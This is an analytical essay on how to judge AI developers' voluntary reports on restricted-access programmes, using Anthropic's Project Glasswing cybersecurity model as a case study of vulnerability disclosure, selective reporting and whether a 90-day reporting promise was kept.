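# How to judge AI developers' voluntary public reports on restricted-access programmes

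## Restricted AI programmes and the reports their developers promise

Companies that build large AI models usually sell access to anyone who accepts the terms and pays. Under a restricted programme, the developer gives a model, or a version with fewer blocks on what it will do, only to organisations or people it has approved. In 2026 the most prominent of these programmes concerned computer security. A model that can find flaws in software is equally useful to people who repair the software and people who want to break into it, so the developer has a reason to choose who uses the model.

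People outside such a programme depend heavily on what the developer chooses to publish. Some developers have therefore made a reporting commitment, which is a public promise, not required by law, to publish specified information about the programme. The leading example is Project Glasswing. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, launched it on 7 April 2026 and promised a public report within 90 days.

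### The launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself. The other eleven were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. They would use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose language model, for defensive security work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code.

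Anthropic did not name those 40. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an independent study from Queen Mary University of London, Mosk (2026) notes that the launch partners are all headquartered in the United States and are among the largest makers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment that other firms depend on. Independent researchers, who earn "bug bounties" by reporting flaws to software companies, got no access. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

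Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The credits pay for use of Anthropic's own model, at a price Anthropic sets. After they run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The donations consist of $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

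### The reason for the restriction

Anthropic feared that Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely within the year, as Nolan (2026) reported on launch day. Its technical case was about exploits, which are working methods of attacking a flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked two models to attack flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Six weeks later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's testers were most worried by the model's ability to also join the pieces into a complete attack. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its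 own tests and also found a step up over earlier models, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Anthropic expected comparable models to spread before long, and wanted defenders to repair the most important systems first. Carlini and colleagues compared language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The researchers expected language models to favour defenders eventually, but thought the period before that might be rough.

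Such a head start helps only if fixes reach users before similar models reach attackers, and if the approved organisations keep the model from people who would misuse it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing*, Jeff Williams, founder of the software-security organisation OWASP, doubted the second condition, calling it "highly questionable" that Anthropic could limit malicious uses. A programme report could supply evidence on both conditions.

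The restriction was Anthropic's own choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks from its models. Readers therefore cannot look to that policy for the conditions that would end the restriction. The launch announcement gives only a loose condition, which is that Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards (measures to prevent or detect misuse). A common safeguard is a classifier, a program that labels requests or answers as harmful.

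Holding back a whole model is rare. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, could name only one earlier case, GPT-2, which OpenAI delayed out of general caution. A developer can also restrict one version and sell another. Fortune (2026) reported that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy newsletter, the two share an underlying model, and Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted.

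### One vulnerability, from discovery to installed fix

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its makers did not intend. Reports on security programmes count vulnerabilities at several stages of repair, and the counts are easy to confuse.

The case is a flaw in wolfSSL, a small open-source library that routers, industrial controllers and other devices use to set up encrypted connections. To confirm that a server is genuine, a device checks the server's digital certificate, which works roughly like an identity card. wolfSSL left out some of the checks on the certificate's signature, so an attacker could have made devices accept a forged certificate.

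A flaw like this starts out as a candidate finding, a possible vulnerability that a model has reported and no person has yet checked. Carlini and colleagues say they usually put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, reading the code and running the program to test their guesses. A last copy is given each bug report and asked to confirm that the flaw is real and interesting. This removes trivial bugs, but the remaining reports have still been checked only by a model.

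People then handle the findings by one of two routes, according to the public dashboard where Anthropic tracks its findings in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). On the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report. On the second, Anthropic sends the finding directly to the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software, who decides whether and how to fix it. Findings sent directly do not get the same independent check, and some maintainers ask to receive them unsorted.

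Anthropic's public page for the wolfSSL finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, shows no assessment by an outside firm; Anthropic's own security team checked the finding. Anthropic logged the flaw and reported it privately on 26 March 2026, twelve days before it announced Glasswing. wolfSSL acknowledged the report the same day. On the dashboard, "acknowledged" means only that the maintainer has responded.

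wolfSSL released the fix on 8 April, in version 5.9.1. Anthropic's dashboard calls this stage "patched upstream", upstream being the original project from which other products take their copy of the code. The maintainer has published a repair at this point, and users may not have installed it.

#### Identifiers and severity

Known vulnerabilities get public numbers so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The main catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), the entry for this flaw, has the number CVE-2026-5194, which wolfSSL reserved on 30 March and published on 9 April. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, issues its own identifiers, called GHSAs after GitHub Security Advisories. One flaw can have both. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* lists a CVE and a GHSA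 for a different wolfSSL bug. Other flaws get a fix but no identifier, because Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Readers therefore can't use the number of identifiers to count flaws or fixes.

The name of the credited finder can also mislead. In the CVE entry, wolfSSL credited "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic", but Anthropic's page attributes the discovery to Claude, without specifying which model. The entry contains neither "Claude" nor "Mythos".

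Severity ratings are low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) distinguishes ratings by source. Claude assigns one when it first analyses the finding, an outside firm may assign another during its check, and the maintainer may assign a third, typically in a published advisory. Claude and the maintainer both rated CVE-2026-5194 critical. Its entry also has a score of 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 scale on which 9 and above is critical.

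These ratings measure how severe a flaw could be where it exists, not how many systems are exposed. According to wolfSSL's release notes, which Openwall (2026) carried on its security mailing list, the flaw affects only copies of the library built with certain combinations of signature methods. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as of 21 April.

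#### Installation

The maintainer does not control the last stage. Few people install wolfSSL knowingly because it comes inside a device such as a router or a controller, so the device maker has to build new firmware and the owner has to load it. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warned that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix, and advised owners to isolate them from the internet.

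Delay matters more once a patch is public, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into exploits. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Nobody keeps a public count of installations for software like wolfSSL. Anthropic concedes on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, and Mosk lists the same gap as a limitation of his study.

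### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

Between March and June, wolfSSL and Anthropic followed a convention called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells the maintainer privately, then publishes the details after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. The delay protects users while the maintainer works, and the deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who might otherwise leave the flaw alone. People have long disagreed about how strictly to apply the deadline. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft quarrelled in 2015 when Google disclosed a vulnerability under a rigid 90-day rule.

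Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws that the company reports before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the target is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for an extension.

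The policy normally delays full technical details for a further 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. The security company VulnCheck complained that the earlier version of the policy appeared to contradict itself about timing. To judge whether a disclosure was late, a reader should therefore check which version applied and exactly what was due. Anthropic published its analysis of the wolfSSL flaw on 2 June, 68 days after the report and 55 days after the patch.

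Each vulnerability has its own 90-day period, which starts when the maintainer is told about it. Glasswing as a whole has a separate 90-day period, which started on 7 April and set the date for Anthropic's public report. A flaw reported to its maintainer in the programme's third month could therefore properly still be secret when the public report came out. On launch day, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found were unpatched, which they gave as their reason for withholding nearly all the details. Silence about a recent finding is thus weak evidence of anything, but silence about one that was patched long ago deserves more suspicion.

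### What outsiders cannot see, and who needs to know

The wolfSSL flaw is unusually easy to follow because the code is open. Much of Glasswing is harder to follow because partners also search their own private code, where a company can find and repair a flaw without leaving any public trace. At first, the programme's terms also required partners to keep their findings within it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened this requirement in May 2026, amid pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. According to Anthropic, the partners themselves had wanted confidentiality, partly because they feared publicity would make them targets.

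Outsiders cannot run the model, apart from the few bodies that Anthropic invites to test it. They cannot see how Anthropic decided which organisations to admit, which ones it turned away, or the logs that would show misuse. Anthropic's terms limit partners to cybersecurity work, but only Anthropic, and perhaps the cloud companies through which some partners reach the model, could tell whether a partner has broken those terms.

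Maintainers have the most immediate interest, since every finding in their software becomes work for them. On 25 June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that they did so because AI now finds flaws faster than the existing disclosure process can handle them. Software users need to know which products have fixes and how urgent those fixes are. Rival AI developers face the same decision about their own models and could learn from how this one turned out. Google is both a rival and a launch partner.

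Legislators have to judge whether voluntary arrangements are enough, and financial regulators have to judge whether the banks they supervise are exposed. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, at the request of the Governor of the Bank of England. Investors also became an audience when Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, just over a week before the June release. After that, statements about how well the model finds flaws or how safely the company controls it could also affect the price of its shares.

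### Programme reports and other developer documents

AI developers publish several kinds of document about safety and misuse. A programme report describes who had access to a restricted programme over a given period, what they found and fixed, and what went wrong. A system card describes a model around the time of its release and presents the developer's tests of its abilities, behaviour and risks. A threat-intelligence report describes how malicious users have tried to exploit the developer's models and what the developer did about it. An incident report reconstructs a particular failure, such as a breach, and describes its causes and the repairs.

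Developers do not always keep to these categories, and a reader may have to gather a programme's results from several documents. Publication dates help show what each document can cover. For example, Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on the day it announced Glasswing, so the card can explain why Anthropic restricted the model but not what the partners later did with it.

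## What makes a report informative

A statement in a programme report is informative if it would probably have read differently had the facts been different. Careful and careless developers alike write that they take security seriously, so this statement gives readers no reason to think better or worse of a developer, though it may be true. A voluntary report can badly mislead readers without containing any false statements.

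### How far a statement should move a reader

The likelihood ratio puts a number on informativeness. It is the probability that the developer would make a statement if some claim about the world were true, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the claim were false. A reader can then revise a belief with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

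Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% belief has odds of 1. News with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves every reader's odds unchanged, whatever they were. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper on how people respond to information, calls such news neutral. He adds that the form of the news makes no difference in principle. A single figure can therefore be very good or very bad news, even when forty pages of charts are neutral.

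In this example, a reader starts with a 50% probability that a restricted programme has helped a lot, meaning that maintainers fixed many more serious flaws ahead of attackers than they would have without it. The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Statement in the report | Probability if the programme helped a lot | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the statement appears | Belief if it is missing |
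|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thousands of flaws found" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Most confirmed flaws patched, with records that outsiders can check | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 31% |

The number of flaws found is weak evidence that a programme achieved much, because a strong model finds flaws whether or not anybody repairs them. A good patch rate is much stronger evidence, because a programme that achieved little would seldom have one. Missing claims are also informative, though easy to overlook. When nearly every developer could make a claim, its absence is fairly strong evidence that a programme achieved little, while its presence is only weak evidence of success.

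Readers who begin with different beliefs can agree on how strong the evidence is. A sceptic who gave the programme a 20% chance of having helped would raise that to 60% on seeing the same patch rate. The two readers would still disagree about how likely the programme is to have helped, but both would have multiplied their starting odds by 6.

How informative a figure is also depends on the question it is used to answer. "Thousands of flaws found" is good evidence that the model can find flaws, since a weak model would not have found so many, but it is poor evidence that software users are safer. Much of the confusion over such figures comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the other.

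If ten partners each praise the programme, and each quotation has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, multiplying the ratios would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 76%. This is valid only if the quotations are independent of one another given the facts. Ten quotations that the developer chose from a larger set are not independent, and together they may be barely stronger evidence than one.

### Why silence might count as bad news

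*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) presents an argument that would make most worries about voluntary reporting unnecessary if it held for AI developers. In its example, a seller has a closed box containing between zero and 100 apples. He knows the number and cannot lie, but he may stay silent. If he does, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". If he announces "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with the seller's words, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

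The same reasoning applies to patch rates. Suppose a developer's true rate could be 90%, 60%, 30% or 10%, and readers think each equally likely. If readers assumed the average of 47.5% for any developer that didn't publish, developers at 90% and 60% would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that a silent developer's rate was either 30% or 10%, and their estimate would fall to 20%. A developer at 30% would then publish too. Only a developer at 10% would have nothing to gain, so readers would infer that a silent developer's rate was 10%. Economists call this process unravelling.

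Grossman built the argument for a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with and will never meet again, which he thought was the case where a seller had most reason to mislead. The argument therefore doesn't require several competing developers or a long record of past reports, only that buyers can work out what a better seller would have said. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing where disclosure is free, but he told readers to treat that conclusion with extreme caution because the argument fails once disclosure is costly.

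### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling happens only if the discloser tells the truth, its statements cost nothing to make or check, and the audience knows that it has the information. A restricted AI programme can fall short on all three conditions.

#### The developer may not know

According to *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of accounting research, one reason managers can withhold information successfully is that outsiders may not know whether they have any. The idea goes back to Dye (1985), who wanted to explain in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version in which a seller tests a product and the test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one,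 and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller's result was bad or inconclusive.

How much protection this gives depends on how likely the developer is to have the figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patch rate is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a developer publishes any good rate it measures and withholds any bad one. If readers are certain that the developer measured the rate, its silence lowers their estimate of the chance that the rate is good from 50% to zero. If they think there is a 70% chance that it did, their estimate falls to 23%. If they think there is a 20% chance, their estimate falls only to 44%, so the developer loses little by keeping quiet.

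Outsiders do not know how much Glasswing partners tell Anthropic about the flaws they fix in their own private code. If a report leaves out those repairs, it could be because the results were poor or because nobody collected them. A developer can easily remove this doubt by publishing a list of what it measures, which also makes it much harder to justify leaving a listed result out of the report.

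#### Disclosure may be costly

If publishing a fact does harm, even a developer with good results may prefer not to publish it. Verrecchia writes that in his earlier models, managers disclose sufficiently good news and withhold the rest, even though investors correctly presume that the withheld news is worse. Investors cannot force full disclosure, because some of the silence may be an innocent attempt to avoid that harm. He finds the most persuasive example of such harm to be giving competitors information they can use. AI developers face this too, and in security work they can also point to the danger of helping attackers.

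#### Nobody may be able to check the claim

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anybody with a scale can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The doctor's claim fails largely because nobody has said what "best" means. A developer's claim that "our safeguards are robust" is vague in the same way.

Verrecchia distinguishes vague but true statements from invented ones. A manager who expects earnings of $1 a share might announce "at least $1", which is true, or $2, which is false. If nobody can check the figure and there is no penalty for a false one, readers have to judge it by the speaker's motives. Verrecchia cites work in which having two audiences, such as investors and competitors, can make a speaker more believable, because the same exaggeration would please one and provoke the other. An AI developer that calls its model dangerously capable may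 impress investors and alarm regulators, so the claim is probably more credible than pure advertising, though it is hard to say how much more.

When quality is hard to verify, sellers can also offer a warranty tied to an event that everyone can observe later, an option Grossman analyses at length. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it built a car well, but buyers can see whether the car breaks down. A developer could similarly announce in advance which visible events would count as a failure of its programme and what it would do if one occurred. A developer risks little by making this promise if it expects to succeed and much more if it expects to fail, so readers can learn from it.

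#### Readers have limited time and may be too trusting

In Milgrom's main model, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not falsify them. He discloses everything if the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. In a variant of the model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of items, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer then assumes that every unreported item is no better than the worst item reported. If a developer with 500 findings describes ten successes, a reader should assume that those ten are the best of the 500.

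Real readers seem to be less suspicious of omissions than theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one participant held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, who then had to act. Theory predicted nearly full disclosure, but senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what they had not been shown, at least without repeated feedback.

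The experiment was a simple game, and professional analysts may do better. But the detail about feedback is still worrying for programme reports, because readers of the first report on a new kind of programme have had no chance to learn what omissions mean, and they may never find out some of the omitted facts.

### Six tests for a programme report

A report is more informative when the developer chose the measures in advance, states a denominator, keeps its definitions stable, includes unfavourable results, gives a point of comparison and provides something an outsider can check.

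**Measures fixed in advance.** Suppose a developer tracks twenty measures and afterwards publishes whichever looks best. Using the invented figures from the table, assume each measure independently has a 60% chance of looking good if the programme helped and a 10% chance if it did not. A helpful programme will almost certainly have at least one good-looking measure, but an unhelpful one has an 88% chance of having one too. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 6 to about 1.14, and a reader who began 50% confident that the programme helped should move only to 53%, rather than 86%. The published figure is still true, but choosing it after seeing the results removes nearly all its value as evidence.

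In the models Verrecchia surveys, firms typically do better by settling their disclosure policy before they know the facts than by letting managers decide afterwards. But the better policy is sometimes to disclose nothing, and he warns that results in this field depend heavily on the assumptions. Committing early also does not make a poor measure informative. A developer that promised in advance to publish the number of flaws found, and did so, would still have told readers little about whether the programme helped.

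A report is more informative when it gives the total behind each count. A thousand patched flaws would be impressive out of 1,200 but poor out of 20,000. Readers also need to know what the total includes, because the numbers of candidate findings, confirmed flaws and flaws reported to maintainers can be very different. Maintainers have had little chance to fix flaws they learned about last week, so a patch rate for flaws reported in a given month is easier to interpret than a rate for all flaws reported to date.

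A developer's reports are easier to compare if they define terms the same way. A developer that counted flaws as "handled" on acknowledgement would have counted the wolfSSL flaw thirteen days earlier than one that waited for the patch. If a developer switched between these definitions from one report to the next, its total could rise without any additional repairs. A new definition is sometimes better, but the developer should then recalculate the old figures.

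A report is more informative if it includes unfavourable results, such as findings that turned out to be false, complaints from maintainers and partners who broke the rules. A developer would rather leave these out, so including them suggests that it did not simply pick the best items. One small, harmless failing is weaker evidence, since a developer might include it to look candid. A statement that a list is complete, or that it covers every case above a stated threshold, is better evidence, because an omission that later came to light would show the statement to be false, whereas it would show only that a list of "highlights" was selective.

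An informative report includes a comparison point, because readers need to know what would have happened without the programme. A result alone supplies neither of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Carlini and colleagues compared the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor by giving them the same Firefox task. To assess the programme itself, a report could compare participating maintainers' repairs with their own repairs from the previous year, or with repairs by similar projects that had no access. Neither comparison would be perfect, because maintainers who join a programme may already be better organised than those who stay out.

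An informative report includes claims that outsiders can check. Anyone can download wolfSSL 5.9.1 and confirm that the fix exists, but outsiders can't confirm that an unnamed partner was pleased. They don't need to check every figure if they can check a sample that the developer did not choose, because a developer that risks exposure on any item has a reason to be accurate about all of them. When findings must stay secret for a time, hash commitments let outsiders confirm later that a document has not changed. Compulsory reporting can also help. Verrecchia mentions the suggestion that required disclosures make voluntary ones more credible.

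The tests are not equally important. A count is almost useless without a denominator, but a patch rate is still worth having even if there is nothing to compare it with. Length is not one of the tests. Grossman observed that sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer tell good sellers from bad. He did think a broad duty to disclose was useful when buyers have no idea what to ask, as with a house that could have many hidden defects. Outsiders are in a similar position with a restricted AI programme, and a short list of standard questions helps to fix this.

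### Security as a reason to withhold

Publishing some details helps attackers. An attacker who reads a description of an unpatched flaw learns where to look, and a working exploit saves them most of the remaining work. The harm falls mainly on software users, who had no say in the decision to publish. Preventing that harm is a better reason to withhold details than protecting trade secrets, which mostly benefits the developer.

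But the danger usually shrinks with time. Verrecchia notes that fading costs can explain why a firm delays information it must eventually release, and coordinated disclosure rests on the same idea. Security concerns should therefore mainly affect when a developer publishes. Devices that are never updated are the exception, because the danger to their owners may never pass.

Aggregate figures carry far less risk. An attacker who learns that maintainers have patched 40% of a programme's confirmed flaws still does not know which products contain the others. Anthropic published a figure of this kind on launch day, when maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. If it was safe to publish the rate at its lowest, there seems little reason to keep later, higher rates secret. The criteria for admitting organisations, the numbers admitted and refused, and the definitions behind each figure are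 no more useful to an attacker.

Some information is useful to the public but risky to publish. Aggregate figures are less safe when they cover a small group, because a statement such as "three critical flaws remain unpatched in this library" would help attackers find the flaws. Partners' names are useful to the public, but partners told Anthropic that they feared becoming targets. A precise account of what a classifier blocks could help people get around it. In such cases a developer can often combine small groups, report by sector, or give the information privately to an independent reviewer who publishes a conclusion.

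A developer can also cite security to hide poor results. If outsiders accept "we cannot discuss this for security reasons" without explanation, they cannot distinguish a dangerous fact from an embarrassing one. An honest developer can reduce this doubt by describing each category of information it withholds, explaining what harm publication would do, and giving a date or event that will end the delay. Readers can then check whether the information appears at that point.

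## Reading the promise and checking whether it was kept

Near the end of its launch announcement, Anthropic committed to "report publicly on what we've learned" within 90 days, as well as on "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed". Whether it kept that commitment depends on how strictly one reads those phrases and on what it published between April and November 2026.

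### The wording

The promise is clear about who had to report and by when. Anthropic itself had to report publicly, so a briefing for partners or regulators would not count. The ninety days from 7 April ended on 6 July. The word "within" allows an earlier date, which matters here. One report is enough, because Anthropic said nothing about repeating it.

The rest of the promise is mostly open. Anthropic named no measures, format or outside reviewer, and critics have sometimes read more into the promise than it offered. In flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a security blogger who had attacked the programme since April told readers to put off any purchase or strategy that relied on the model's abilities until 6 July, "when Anthropic's promised report is due for independent review". He also complained that Anthropic had admitted more partners before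 "the verification the program promised". A review would have made the report far more useful, but the lack of one does not break a promise, because Anthropic's announcement did not promise verification.

Anthropic promised to report on vulnerabilities fixed, which is more demanding than reporting only on vulnerabilities found. Fixes are also better evidence that the programme helped, so a reader checking whether Anthropic kept its promise should look for them first.

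The exception, "that can be disclosed", plainly limits the improvements and probably the fixes too, but it does not limit "what we've learned", so Anthropic committed to publishing its general lessons whatever the state of any particular flaw. It did not say who would decide what can be disclosed, or on what grounds. The wording would let the company withhold a fact because it would help attackers, because a partner had not agreed to its release, or because the company preferred to keep it private.

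Anthropic controlled part of the second obstacle through its confidentiality terms, which it loosened in May. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, partners could then share findings with regulators, other companies' security teams and the public. Partners could still choose not to share findings, but Anthropic could no longer cite its own contract as the reason.

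The rules on coordinated disclosure give a rough idea of how much Anthropic could have published about flaws in open-source software. In May Anthropic said that the normal practice, and its own policy, was to publish 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if that came sooner. Anthropic counted 97 of its open-source findings as patched by 22 May. Forty-five days after that is 6 July, so the usual waiting period had ended for all 97 by the day the report was due, barring special arrangements with individual maintainers. Anthropic still had a good security reason to withhold details of many other flaws, but not of these 97.

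### What Anthropic published, by date

| Date (2026) | Days since launch | Publication | Bearing on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | 3 | Security advice from Anthropic's own teams | An "initial set" of recommendations |
| 22 May | 45 | *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, with the dashboard | Lessons, and numbers found and fixed |
| 2 June | 56 | Expansion to about 150 more organisations | Repeats the partners' total from May |
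| 6 July | 90 | No new report found | Deadline |
| 26 August | 141 | Dashboard update | Newer figures for open-source software |
| 6 October | 182 | Survey figures from 33 organisations | First overall number of patches |
| 2 November | 209 | Dashboard update | Newer figures for open-source software |

#### The May update

The update of 22 May is the fullest account Anthropic gave before the deadline. Its main lesson was that flaws were now being found faster than people could verify, report and patch them. Anthropic wrote that several maintainers were short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down.

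Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had told them about. It gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were still well inside the 90-day window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and its findings were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. The last reason reflects badly on the programme, and a company reporting only good news would have left it out.

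The update gave much less detail about partners' own software, where most of the programme's work was happening. Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but it didn't give a total for how many they had fixed. As examples, it reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and that Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of websites, had found 2,000 bugs. Anthropic said it could not yet fully detail partners' findings without putting users at risk. That is a fair reason to withhold descriptions of individual flaws, but not to withhold the total number fixed across all partners.

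Another possible explanation is that Anthropic did not have the number. The figures on partners that it published in October came from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic had promised in April to report on fixes, but it may not have arranged for its partners to tell it about them.

Outside readers disagreed about what kind of document the May update was. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier called it a status report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries, found something "fishy" in the data that he could not explain, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. Flyingpenguin treated the update as interim and kept waiting for July.

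Anthropic revises its dashboard in place, so a reader who wants to know what the company claimed on a given day needs a dated copy. For the launch, there is Alan Coopersmith's 23 May post to the oss-security mailing list, which records Anthropic's claim of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 patched ones. The 97 covers every level of severity, while the 75 in the update covers only the top two.

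#### From June to the deadline

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new member organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It repeated the figure of ten thousand flaws but contained no new results. Anthropic said it intended to shift its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them, which made an account of fixes more relevant than it had been in April.

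On the same day, Anthropic kept a smaller promise. It had said in the May update that it would release its full analysis of the wolfSSL certificate flaw "in the coming weeks", and it did so 11 days later. The promise was for one specific document about a flaw that the maintainer had already patched, so it was easy to keep and easy for anyone to check.

No separate report seems to have followed by 6 July, and the dashboard did not change either. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher who has tracked Glasswing since its first week, wrote in early September that the ledger, the dashboard's list of individual findings, had not been updated between 22 May and the previous week (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic dates that update 26 August. The company's newest public figures were therefore 45 days old on the day of the deadline, and it published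 no newer ones for another seven weeks.

Searches up to 19 November 2026 found no separate 90-day report. On that date, the launch page still contained the original promise but neither mentioned nor linked to a report fulfilling it, although Anthropic had added a note at the top in October about a new access programme. A reader commenting on flyingpenguin's article had asked whether Anthropic met the July deadline, and nobody had answered as of mid-November.

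Anthropic could still have published a report in an obscure place or under an unexpected title, but a company that had met a public deadline would usually want people to know. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that Anthropic published a separate report, and the searches had a 95% chance of finding it if it existed. Finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists to about 5%. If the searches had only an 80% chance of finding it, the probability falls to 17%.

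#### The October survey

Anthropic came closest to giving the promised account of fixes on 6 October, three months after the deadline, in an announcement that it was merging Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. That program lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer blocks. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found about 5,500 more between April and October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), an Italian report of the same announcement, added that the partner data came from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had come out. If each patch fixed one vulnerability, about 7% of those found had been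 fixed.

Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because so few partners had answered. By June it had announced about 200 members, roughly six times the number that responded, so a multiple of five is about right if partners who did not answer found nearly as many flaws on average as those who did. That assumption is generous, because organisations that used the model heavily would have more to report and more reason to reply. Many of the newer members had also joined only in June or later.

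The survey covers April to July, almost exactly the period a 90-day report would have covered. Anthropic evidently could disclose a total for patches, and it is hard to see why doing so would have been dangerous in July but not in October. Collecting the answers may have taken that long. A developer in this position can say so on the due date, so that readers know the figure has been postponed rather than dropped.

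### Whether the May update was the report

Anthropic has a fairly strong case that it kept the promise as literally worded. The update was public, came out well within 90 days, used the phrase "what we've learned", and gave the number of serious open-source flaws that maintainers had fixed. The April sentence did not rule out reporting at the halfway point. If Anthropic had written in May that this was the promised report, critics could have objected that it contained too little, but not that it was late.

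Anthropic called the post "initial", described it as covering the first weeks, and promised "much more detail about what we've learned" once patches were widely deployed. Readers could reasonably conclude that a fuller report was coming, and the only date they had for one was 6 July. The later detail had no deadline, because Anthropic tied it to wide deployment of patches, which nobody measures for most software. Anthropic had replaced a date with a condition that only it could declare met, and it did not announce the change.

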